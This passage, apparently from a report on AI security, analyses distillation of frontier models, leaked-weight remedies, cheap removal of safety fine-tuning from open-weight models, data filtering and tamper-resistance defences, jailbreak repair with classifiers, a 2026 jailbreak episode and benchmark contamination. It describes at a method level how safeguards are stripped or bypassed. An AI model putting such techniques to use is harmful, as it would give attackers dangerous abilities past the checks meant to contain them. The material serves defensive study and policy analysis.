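as small as possible, where *p*_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student gives answer *y* to question *x*. The sum is small when the student finds the teacher's answers likely. Developers routinely use the method on their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

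Training one model to imitate another can cost very little. In March 2023, a team at Stanford University generated 52,000 examples with an OpenAI model for less than $500, then used them to fine-tune the smallest LLaMA model for less than $100. In the team's short comparison, people preferred the answers of the resulting model, Alpaca, about as often as those of the OpenAI model. The test mostly covered everyday requests such as writing emails, so it does not show that Alpaca had acquired all of the OpenAI model's knowledge.

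US officials now treat distillation as a threat to national security. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that China-based AI companies were using distillation against leading US models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Townsend describes it as an attack that captures a model's outputs and tries to understand its reasoning before training a different model. Anthropic had already accused three Chinese companies in February of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary business customer could easily exceed, so a simple cap on requests would not have caught the accounts.

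While someone is distilling a model, the host still has all its controls. It can look for accounts that behave alike, ban them, and hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training a student model. Each of these measures burdens honest customers, who may also want to see the reasoning or send requests in bulk. But the host has time to act, whereas a thief who copies a weights file needs to succeed only once.

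The host cannot take back answers the competitor has already collected. If the host bans the competitor on the hundredth day, the competitor still has the answers from the first 99 and can use them to train one student after another. The host also cannot remove what a student has learned. The loss is narrower than a theft of weights, since the student learns only what the questions brought out, and the competitor has to start collecting again when the host releases a better model. However, a faithful copy keeps the original model's caution at first, while a student may acquire the teacher's skills without that caution, because its maker chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

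### Takedowns and lawsuits

A takedown works best when it is quick. If an employee uploads weights by mistake and the hosting site removes them within minutes, finding no downloads in its logs, the developer may have lost nothing. Once people have downloaded the file, removal only makes it harder to find. In the LLaMA case, removing the Hugging Face copies did not affect the torrent. Hosting sites can also use their terms of service to remove versions altered for harmful purposes, although the number of uploads makes this a continuing task.

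US copyright law gives developers a fast but weak way to get leaked weights taken down. A website that promptly removes material after a copyright owner complains is protected from liability, so most sites comply. The person who uploaded it can object, and the site then normally has to restore the material after 10 to 14 working days unless the owner goes to court. The developer might lose in court, because copyright protects human authorship and it is unsettled whether that covers weights set by an automatic training process.

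Trade secret law suits a theft better than copyright law does, because a court can stop someone from using a secret they knew was stolen, whether or not anyone holds a copyright in it. But it protects only information that is still secret, so a developer's case against strangers gets weaker as the weights spread, and the developer has to sue quickly. It also needs a defendant within the court's reach. Courts can do much less about a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous message board user than about a company with a known address and money to lose.

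Legal action is more useful for keeping stolen weights out of commercial products than for preventing misuse. A well-known company would risk a great deal by selling a service that runs on a rival's stolen model, but a criminal who runs the same model at home to plan attacks is already breaking the law and has little more to fear from a copyright claim.

### Tracing a copy

A developer that shares weights with several customers can mark each copy to identify the source of a leak. In 2017 Yusuke Uchida and colleagues published a way to do this. The developer picks a secret table of random numbers, *X*, and a group of the model's weights, *w*. During training, a small penalty adjusts *w* until the sums in *Xw* have a chosen pattern of signs. The developer reads a positive sum as 1 and a negative one as 0, so the signs encode a serial number. A model has so many weights that this hardly affects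 its performance, and 32 such sums can distinguish more than four billion copies.

In the team's experiments, the mark survived fine-tuning and the deletion of more than half of the model's weights. Later researchers found ways to detect and overwrite such marks, and two customers can compare their copies to see where the copies differ. A mark is therefore most likely to identify a leaker who does not expect it, as may have happened with the employee who leaked Mistral's model.

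Tracing also requires access to the stolen model, through either the file or a service that runs it. A developer can read a serial number only if it has the file, and a thief who runs the model in private never has to show it to anyone. Other marks can be checked without the file. The developer trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions, then asks a suspicious online service those questions. This could expose a company that sells access to a stolen model, but not someone who uses it alone. If the thief took the master copy from the developer's own servers, the mark shows only that the model belongs to the developer, which can help in court but does not identify the thief.

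Mistral learned where its leak came from, but people could still download Miqu, the leaked model. Marking mainly helps before a leak, because customers and employees who know that a leak will lead back to them have a reason to be more careful.

### Waiting for the model to become outdated

A developer that cannot recover its leaked model can hope that the model becomes obsolete. This happened with LLaMA and Miqu, which few people would choose today. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) agrees. On this argument, a leak only gives the thief early access to capabilities that everyone will soon be able to download for free.

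Some developers expect other models to match their own most worrying abilities. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its models could, without sufficient safeguards, find and exploit security weaknesses across multiple computer systems, and that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon be comparable. But in the same statement it announced tighter controls on access to its weights, so it evidently did not think that comparable open models would make its own weights less worth guarding.

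A leaked model can be outdated as a product and still be dangerous. Its commercial value falls when a better model appears, because customers compare it with the best one available. The harm it can do depends on what it can do and how well people can defend against it. If a model can guide someone through making a dangerous virus, the release of a more capable model the following year does not make the virus any less dangerous.

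A small calculation shows how much of each side's case is right. Let *L* be the number of months before open models match the leaked one, and *D* the number of months before defenders have made its dangerous ability harmless. After a leak, attackers can use the ability for *D* months. Without the leak they would have had it only from month *L* to month *D*, or not at all if the defenders finished first. The leak therefore adds

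min(*L*, *D*)

months of danger. Suppose that open models would catch up in six months and hospitals need 18 months to repair the software flaws that the leaked model can find. The leak then adds six months, and the hospitals are exposed for 18 months instead of 12. The believer in obsolescence is right that the leak's own contribution stops growing when open models catch up. But the danger itself lasts for the full 18 months.

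The calculation also depends on somebody else releasing an equally dangerous model. Developers of open models may hold one back, or remove the relevant material from the data before training. If no open model ever offers the ability, *L* has no limit and the leak accounts for all 18 months. The general lag between open and closed models is then a poor guide, because the lag for the particular dangerous ability may be much different.

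How long *D* lasts varies by field. In computer security, defenders can use newer models to find and repair the flaws that an old model would exploit, so a stolen model may lose its power if people install the repairs. The outlook is worse in biology. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase it. Vaccines and other medical defences also take a long time to develop.

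A developer can help to shorten *D*, and it has an advantage over others because it still has its own copy of the model and knows how it was built. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* argues that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model must include the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning. A developer can run the same test on its own copy of a stolen model, removing the safeguards and training it further as a thief might. It can then tell hospitals, software makers or public health agencies which abilities to prepare for first.

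## Can safeguards be built to survive the release of weights?

A developer cannot maintain or repair a safeguard on a copy it does not control, so a lasting safeguard has to be built into the weights before they get out. Separate filters don't meet this requirement, because anyone running a copy can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but they are easy to remove.

This is because of the order in which a model learns. It gets most of its knowledge in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict trillions of words of text. The fine-tuning that follows is much briefer and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, tends to cover up that knowledge rather than remove it. An attacker therefore needs only a little training to stop the model from refusing, and doesn't have to teach it any chemistry or biology. Toh and Jain cite one experiment in which researchers undid the safety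 training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another in which about a hundred examples were enough. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so honest users may remove them by accident. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to bring out the harmful knowledge without training the model.

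Newer models are no more resistant to tampering. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They graded harmfulness from 0 for a refusal to 1 for specific, convincing help, and every model scored above 0.74 after tampering. These models had at most about 8 billion weights, but in first tests on larger ones, a 32-billion-weight model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-weight model 0.93.

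*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. Developers can only hope to make this burdensome, so it is more useful to ask how much work it takes to remove a safeguard than whether it can be removed.

### Leaving dangerous material out

A more promising approach is to keep the dangerous material out of pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this in 2025 with text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter first searches every document for words on a list, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these words and go straight into the training data. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those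 it classifies as dangerous. Because the classifier checks so few documents, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of the pretraining set.

The team then trained several models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the others on filtered data. Each had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens of text. For comparison, the team also added two defences to the unfiltered model after training. The first was *circuit breaking*, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and the second combined circuit breaking with training against simulated interference.

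To measure what the models had learned, the team used multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the standard set right, against 25% for random guessing, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

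The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of risky biology, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. This was more than ten times what the added defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking. The team found no loss in the filtered models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

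However, a model that has not learned something can still use information about it supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and put a scientific abstract containing the answer into each prompt. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Circuit breaking largely prevented that, which is a good reason to use both methods. But no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model. That is less reassuring if a dangerous project requires finding and connecting many papers, which experts do better than novices. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large model trained on the subject is similarly better at finding and connecting papers than one without that training.

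The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping that an attacker would have to correct errors as well as fill gaps. This didn't help, and it often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

### Later tests of filtering

Other researchers have since found that filtering works better than the alternatives, though sometimes by a smaller margin. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports new attacks on one of the filtered models at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. At the highest rate, the model passed 60% on the biology questions after about 126 steps. Models with defences added after training took between 20 and 66 steps, and an undefended one took 10. At a lower rate, the filtered model was still below 60% after 510 steps, but a defender has to assume that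 an attacker will find the most effective rate. The two teams' step counts are not directly comparable because they used different questions and training settings.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors grew with the size of the model. But they measure the model's ability before anyone attacks it, and an attacker doesn't have to repeat all the missing training. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models on medical text, the one with the finest filter needed 13 times as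 many tokens to catch up as a model that had undergone unlearning, which is a real advantage but much smaller than the factor of 7,000.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. During pretraining on filtered text, it regularly inserted a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents that had been removed. In a model with about one billion weights, an attacker had to train on 2.09 million tokens to restore the lost medical ability, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in this one. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the number used in pretraining.

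The best evidence on cost comes from biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences. Scientists use these models to predict how mutations affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to design a more dangerous virus. The team trained models with up to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data. Filtering out the viral proteins made the larger models clearly worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, with almost no loss elsewhere. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing. The cost rose with model size, and at the same prices the model with 650 million weights took about $15.

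There is little evidence from much larger models. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, whose larger version has about 120 billion weights. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they removed it, so it is hard to tell whether filtering itself failed or only the filter used for that model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Toxic language, for example, draws on ordinary words that a model will learn anyway. Computer security raises another difficulty, because much of the text that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to find and repair flaws. Removing that text would make the model less useful to defenders too.

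A developer could avoid that sacrifice by confining the dangerous knowledge to a small set of weights during training and deleting those weights before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could then keep the full model for trusted users and publish the reduced one. But the protection would be lost if the full model leaked.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Instead of keeping knowledge out, a developer can try to make a finished model hard to retrain. The best-known method, TAR, rehearses attacks during training. Roughly, it looks for weights *θ* that make

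*L*(*θ*) − *λH*(*A*(*θ*))

as small as possible. Here *L* is the model's error on ordinary tasks, *A*(*θ*) is the model after a simulated attack, and *H* is its error on dangerous tasks at that point. The number *λ* sets how much the developer cares about the second aim. If the method succeeds, the model works well as released and stays bad at dangerous tasks after an attack.

Developers can train a model to resist only a few kinds of attack, and a real attacker will try others. Casper and colleagues observe that inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but in other researchers' tests the best defences last only several hundred steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* states that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes are enough to break them.

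Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these methods on three models, and none withstood the full range of attacks. They also tested a model that TAR's inventors published. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than that of the unprotected model, but its score on the general knowledge test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before anyone attacked it. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Few people would choose such a model if they could download a better one without the defence.

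The methods did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, one carefully tuned defence cut a model's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore keep a company from accidentally removing a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model on its own records, but it does little against someone who is trying to remove them.

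Rosati and colleagues give a mathematical reason to doubt that methods of this kind can ever stop a determined attacker. Their own defence greatly enlarges some of the factors by which the model's layers stretch their input, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's answers stay the same, but ordinary fine-tuning makes it break down. They proved that an attacker can undo this by making the model bigger. If a model has *n* layers and its largest stretching factor is *M*, then (*k* − 1)*n* extra layers are enough to bring the factor down to *M*^(1/*k*). With *M* = 10,000 and *k* = 4, the attacker ends up with four times as many layers and a factor of 10. The developer can multiply *M* again, but the number of layers the attacker needs rises much more slowly than *M* does. The proof concerns changes to a finished model, so it doesn't rule out filtering, which changes what the model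 learns during training.

### Releasing weights in a protected form

Some researchers have tried to publish weights in a form that people can run but not alter. One scheme, TaylorMLP, replaces some of a model's weights with the coefficients of a *Taylor series*, a sum that approximates a function around a chosen point. Users can compute the model's answers from these coefficients without seeing the original weights. The scheme also slows the model by a factor of up to eight, to discourage large-scale abuse.

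The inventors argued only informally that nobody could work backwards to the weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaced these arguments with exact definitions of security in the style of cryptography. In the simplest definition, a developer trains a model with weights *W* and publishes a disguised version, *W*′. An attacker who sees only *W*′ produces a guess, *W*\*. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of making *W*\* practically the same as *W*.

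Keeping the exact weights from an attacker is a low bar, because the attacker might do plenty of harm without them. Yang and colleagues defined two stricter standards. The first requires that nobody can run the model faster than the scheme intends, and the second that nobody can tell which of two sets of weights a disguised version came from. They proved that, under reasonable assumptions, any scheme that meets either standard also meets the simplest one. They then recovered the original weights from TaylorMLP, so it fails all three.

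A better way of disguising the weights might survive that attack, but hiding them would not be enough, because the user can still ask the model anything, try jailbreaks in private, or train a second model on its answers. Making the model eight times slower also matters little to someone who needs only a few good answers.

Stronger protections require the developer to stay involved. It can keep part of the model on its own servers, tie the model to approved hardware, or encrypt the model so that users need the developer's help with each question. Casper and colleagues treat these as possible stages on the way to an open release, because none lets users run the whole model independently. They also consider these methods immature. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and computing on encrypted data is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, a tiny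 fraction of the number in a leading model.

### What an attack costs

When researchers call a model "resistant", they usually mean that retraining it took many steps or tokens. But an attacker has to pay for computing power, suitable data and skilled work, and many steps may still be cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone could undo the filtering in the O'Brien team's models for less than $100 of computing, with a single run costing about $50. The twentyfold gain in *DETER* raises the cost of the successful run from about a fifth of a cent to about four cents, at the prices Maiwald and colleagues assume and by the usual rule of six calculations per weight per token.

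These costs are low partly because the models are small. The $50 run would cost about $5,000 on a model a hundred times larger than O'Brien's if the larger model needed the same amount of text, though nobody has shown that it would.

Data may be the greater obstacle. Protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues could reasonably leave out the cost of finding them, but text on some dangerous subjects is scarce, and only an expert may be able to tell which of it is correct. In their experiments, a model generally had to be trained on proteins from a particular family of viruses to perform well on that family. Restricting access to a few dangerous datasets might therefore keep filtering effective for longer. The cost of skill is harder to estimate. Some people who would misuse a model can't fine-tune one today, but AI systems that write and run code increasingly do that work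 for them.

How much it helps to raise the cost of an attack depends on who is attacking. A hobbyist might have $200 to spend, a criminal group $20,000 and an intelligence agency $20 million.

| Cost of the attack | Hobbyist | Criminal group | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Can pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| $500 | Cannot pay | Can pay | Can pay |
| $5,000 | Cannot pay | Can pay | Can pay |
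| $50,000 | Cannot pay | Cannot pay | Can pay |

Each row raises the attacker's cost tenfold. The first increase stops the hobbyist, the second stops no one else, and the third stops the criminals. In general, raising the cost from *C* to 10*C* stops only attackers whose budgets lie between the two. No increase in the table stops the agency, which could easily spend far more than $50,000.

Once one person has removed a safeguard and uploaded the altered model, everyone else can download it for free, so a hobbyist may not have to remove the safeguard at all. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Removing a safeguard therefore has to be expensive enough to deter the best-funded person who is willing to share the result. A stolen model may be safer in this respect than a published one, if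 the thief keeps it private.

Any remaining protection weakens as attacks get cheaper. If the cost of an attack halves every *h* years, a tenfold advantage disappears after *h* × log₂10, or about 3.3*h*, years. With a halving every two years, an attack that costs $50,000 today would cost $5,000 in less than seven years, and the criminal group could afford it in less than three. A host can improve its defences as attacks get cheaper, but a released model keeps the defences it had when it got out. A delay of almost three years may still justify the cost of the safeguards. In the earlier example, hospitals needed 18 months to repair the flaws that a leaked model could find, so they would finish in time unless someone richer published an unguarded copy first.

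## How lasting is the damage from a published jailbreak?

The host of a model cannot make readers forget a published jailbreak, but it can make what they know less useful. How well that works depends on what the publication gave away, which may be any of these:

- a *prompt*, the exact wording that got past the safeguards
- a *technique*, the general idea behind the prompt, which readers can use to write new ones
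- the knowledge that a weakness exists, even without the details
- harmful information that someone has already obtained from the model

| What got out | Hosted model | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt | The host can block it, usually quickly | It works until the holder installs an update |
| A technique | The host can block much of it, but new variations may get through | It works until the holder installs an update |
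| Knowledge of a weakness | The host can remove the weakness | The weakness stays until the holder installs an update |
| Harmful information | No repair to the model helps | No repair to the model helps |

A published prompt is the easiest disclosure to block, because the host knows what to look for. A published technique lets readers write prompts that the host has never seen. Learning only that a weakness exists helps an attacker less, but it suggests that a search will succeed, which matters when finding a jailbreak can take days of work.

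The host cannot take back harmful information once it has got out, but other people can sometimes make it useless, for instance by fixing a software flaw that the jailbroken model found.

A jailbreak adds less danger to downloaded copies of a model, because fine-tuning can remove their refusals anyway. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on attacks by a UK AI Security Institute team, reports much less progress in protecting models when attackers have the weights.

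### How a host repairs a jailbreak

A *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, is usually the easiest part of a hosted model to change. Anthropic writes rules about what its models may help with, generates artificial examples from those rules, and trains its classifiers on the examples. When a new jailbreak technique appears, a host can add examples of it and retrain the classifier without changing the large model.

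Some weaknesses require a new design. In 2025 Anthropic used one classifier to read requests and another to read answers, but the pair missed some exchanges that look harmful only when the request and answer are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer alongside the request. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing, so the team added a lighter first check that sends it only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check uses calculations that the model already makes while writing its answer. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the whole system increases computing by only about 1%.

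A host can also train the model itself to refuse the new kind of request. This takes longer, and the developer has to check that the training has not changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

Account limits catch some of what the classifiers miss. Suppose a classifier lets through one attempt in 100, each attempt is independent, and an attacker keeps trying variations. The probability of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the host closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the probability falls to about 10%, and the attacker has to start again with a new account.

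A host has to keep records to notice such patterns. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic admits that this policy hurts its relations with customers, but defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks.

### The cost in refused requests

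A classifier in effect scores each exchange for danger, and the host blocks exchanges that score above a threshold it chooses. If the host lowers the threshold, it stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers wrongly refused 0.38% of harmless requests, and the January 2026 version wrongly refused 0.05%.

Most refusals go to honest users because attacks are rare. If ten further requests were attacks and the classifier caught them all, 98% of its refusals would still go to users making harmless requests.

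Those classifiers screen for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which ordinary users seldom make. Computer security requests are harder to screen, because a programmer checking their own code for flaws may ask the same questions as an attacker. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to block many computer security requests that it considered probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these a "safety margin" and explains that a jailbreak may unlock some of them without unlocking the model's dangerous abilities. Anthropic reduces the inconvenience by sending blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, but a customer who paid for the newer one still gets a weaker answer.

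### How long a repair takes

Developers and outside researchers disagree about how quickly a host can fix a jailbreak. Google says it does not run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixes require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reject this argument because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models before release.

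Anthropic's experience supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave on known techniques. After Amazon's researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic expects the answers that still get through to be too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more in its announcement.

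Google has a better case about the underlying weakness. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, points out that models learn where to refuse from examples, and no model generalises perfectly from them. Blocking one class of jailbreaks leaves others to find. But a host can block the attacks it knows about without solving that problem, so the long-term difficulty is a poor reason to leave a reported jailbreak alone.

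### Protection rises and falls

Davies's team eventually broke every model it tested, but some took much longer than others. The team broke one in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public, and needed more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies credits the improvement to the companies' investment, since more capable models were only slightly harder to break. The improvement was uneven. On one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

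Cunningham and colleagues found a similar improvement when testers attacked successive versions of Anthropic's classifiers. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and the team counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it succeeded on more than five. The testers found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the oldest version, and one in 198,000 attempts against the January 2026 version. Four attacks on the oldest version got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. More than 1,700 hours of testing against the January version produced no universal jailbreak.

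That record depends partly on who was looking for jailbreaks. The bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak for the previous version either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort.

Attackers then improved their methods. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute developed a way to search for jailbreaks that CNAS considers the strongest so far against closed models. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for that model. By August, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, researchers had used a universal jailbreak to get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship.

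These results do not prove that the January defence failed, because GPT-5.5 is another company's model with its own safeguards, and the government's specialists may be much better attackers than most bounty hunters. But hours of unsuccessful testing measure a defence only against the attacks the testers know how to make, so the January figure became a weaker guide to safety once a better method existed in February.

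### The Claude Fable 5 episode

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which it considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, to a small group of partners for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards. Amazon's researchers soon bypassed some of these safeguards and told Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials on 11 June and described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day.

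On 12 June the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. Late that afternoon the Commerce Department ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Dawn reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

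Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for what Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" in a letter described by Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW confirms the date of the order, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* confirms the date it was lifted. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

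Accounts of how serious the jailbreak was differ widely. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. An official cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said a company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos itself. Officials also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns, which a source close to the company denied.

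Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow. On 12 June it wrote that it had seen the technique identify only a few minor flaws that were already known. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) describes the restriction as bypassed, which is consistent with either account because the disagreement is over what the bypass made possible.

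Anthropic's version has more evidence. The company named the models it used, so others can repeat much of the comparison, while the officials' claims reached the press without test results. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot to lose, since investors had recently valued it at $965 billion and it was preparing to go public.

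Claims of a jailbreak can also be wrong. The same month, a researcher published what seemed to be dangerous answers from Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of them had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The government's remedy worked quickly because Fable 5 was a hosted model, so Anthropic could withdraw it from everyone, add a classifier and bring it back.

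### Grading a jailbreak

CNAS blames part of the crisis on the lack of any agreed way to judge a jailbreak, and proposes four axes:

- *Universality* is the range of requests on which it works, from a single prompt to many prompts across several fields.
- *Depth* is how long it keeps working, from one exchange to a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- *Unlocks* are the abilities or information it releases, and how dangerous they are.
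- *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one expert team to anyone who can read a published prompt.

Anthropic and its partners have drafted a similar scale for computer security, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS). It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The grader scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can find it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of finding, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The total score sets a minimum level, which the grader may raise, for example if the developer has no fix in prospect. But if the jailbreak offers attackers nothing new, the grading stops at level 0.

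A shared scale for grading jailbreaks would not have settled the argument over Fable 5, because the two sides disagreed about the facts a grader would need. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new and belongs at level 0, whereas opening the full abilities of Mythos would have scored high. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new scale but warn that developers who grade jailbreaks of their own models have reason to understate their severity.

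After a jailbreak becomes public, people can still reduce the problem on most of CNAS's axes. A host can retrain its classifiers until a universal jailbreak works on only a few requests, and can cut off suspicious accounts before they finish a long task. Defenders can also make the unlocked information less dangerous. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but would now score 0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

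The CJS score also falls when other freely available models acquire the same dangerous ability, so a lower score does not always mean the world is safer.

Once a jailbreak prompt is published, nobody can restrict it again to the few people who first knew it. Even a good fix may not make up for the larger audience. Suppose ten people know a technique that always works, and each uses it once, for ten successes. If 100,000 people then read about it and the model's host cuts its success rate to 1%, one attempt each still produces 1,000 successes.

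Readers can also try a published technique on other companies' models, or save it for later models. Davies succeeded in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research in which one of them combined simple, publicly available techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. A host therefore needs to keep every jailbreak it learns of and try them all on each new model. It should also retest them whenever it relaxes a classifier to reduce false alarms, because an old prompt may start to work again.

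## Can a contaminated benchmark be repaired?

A host can keep adjusting its filters after a jailbreak leaks, but test writers have no such control after their questions leak, because other companies' models may already have learned them. They can correct mistakes in the benchmark or write new questions, but they cannot make a model forget the old ones. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) observe in *M-GATE* that people can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but cannot undo it. Only the model's developer could try to remove the test questions, which is as hard as removing private records from a model.

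### How test questions reach a model

Contamination often happens by accident. Developers gather training text by crawling the web, and the crawl picks up benchmark files from public code sites, as well as blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists these routes along with fine-tuning on questions much like the benchmark's and deliberate inclusion by developers who want a higher leaderboard rank. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, add distillation, since a student model can learn test material from a teacher model trained on it.

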